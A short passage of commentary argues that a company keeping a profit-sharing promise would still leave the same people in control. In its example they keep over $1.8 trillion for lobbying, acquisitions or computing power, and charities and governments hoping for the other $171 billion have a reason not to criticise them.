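Even if the company kept its promise, the same people would control it. In the example, they would have more than $1.8 trillion of that year's profit left to spend on lobbying, acquisitions or more computing power. Charities and governments hoping for a share of the other $171 billion would also have a reason not to criticise them.
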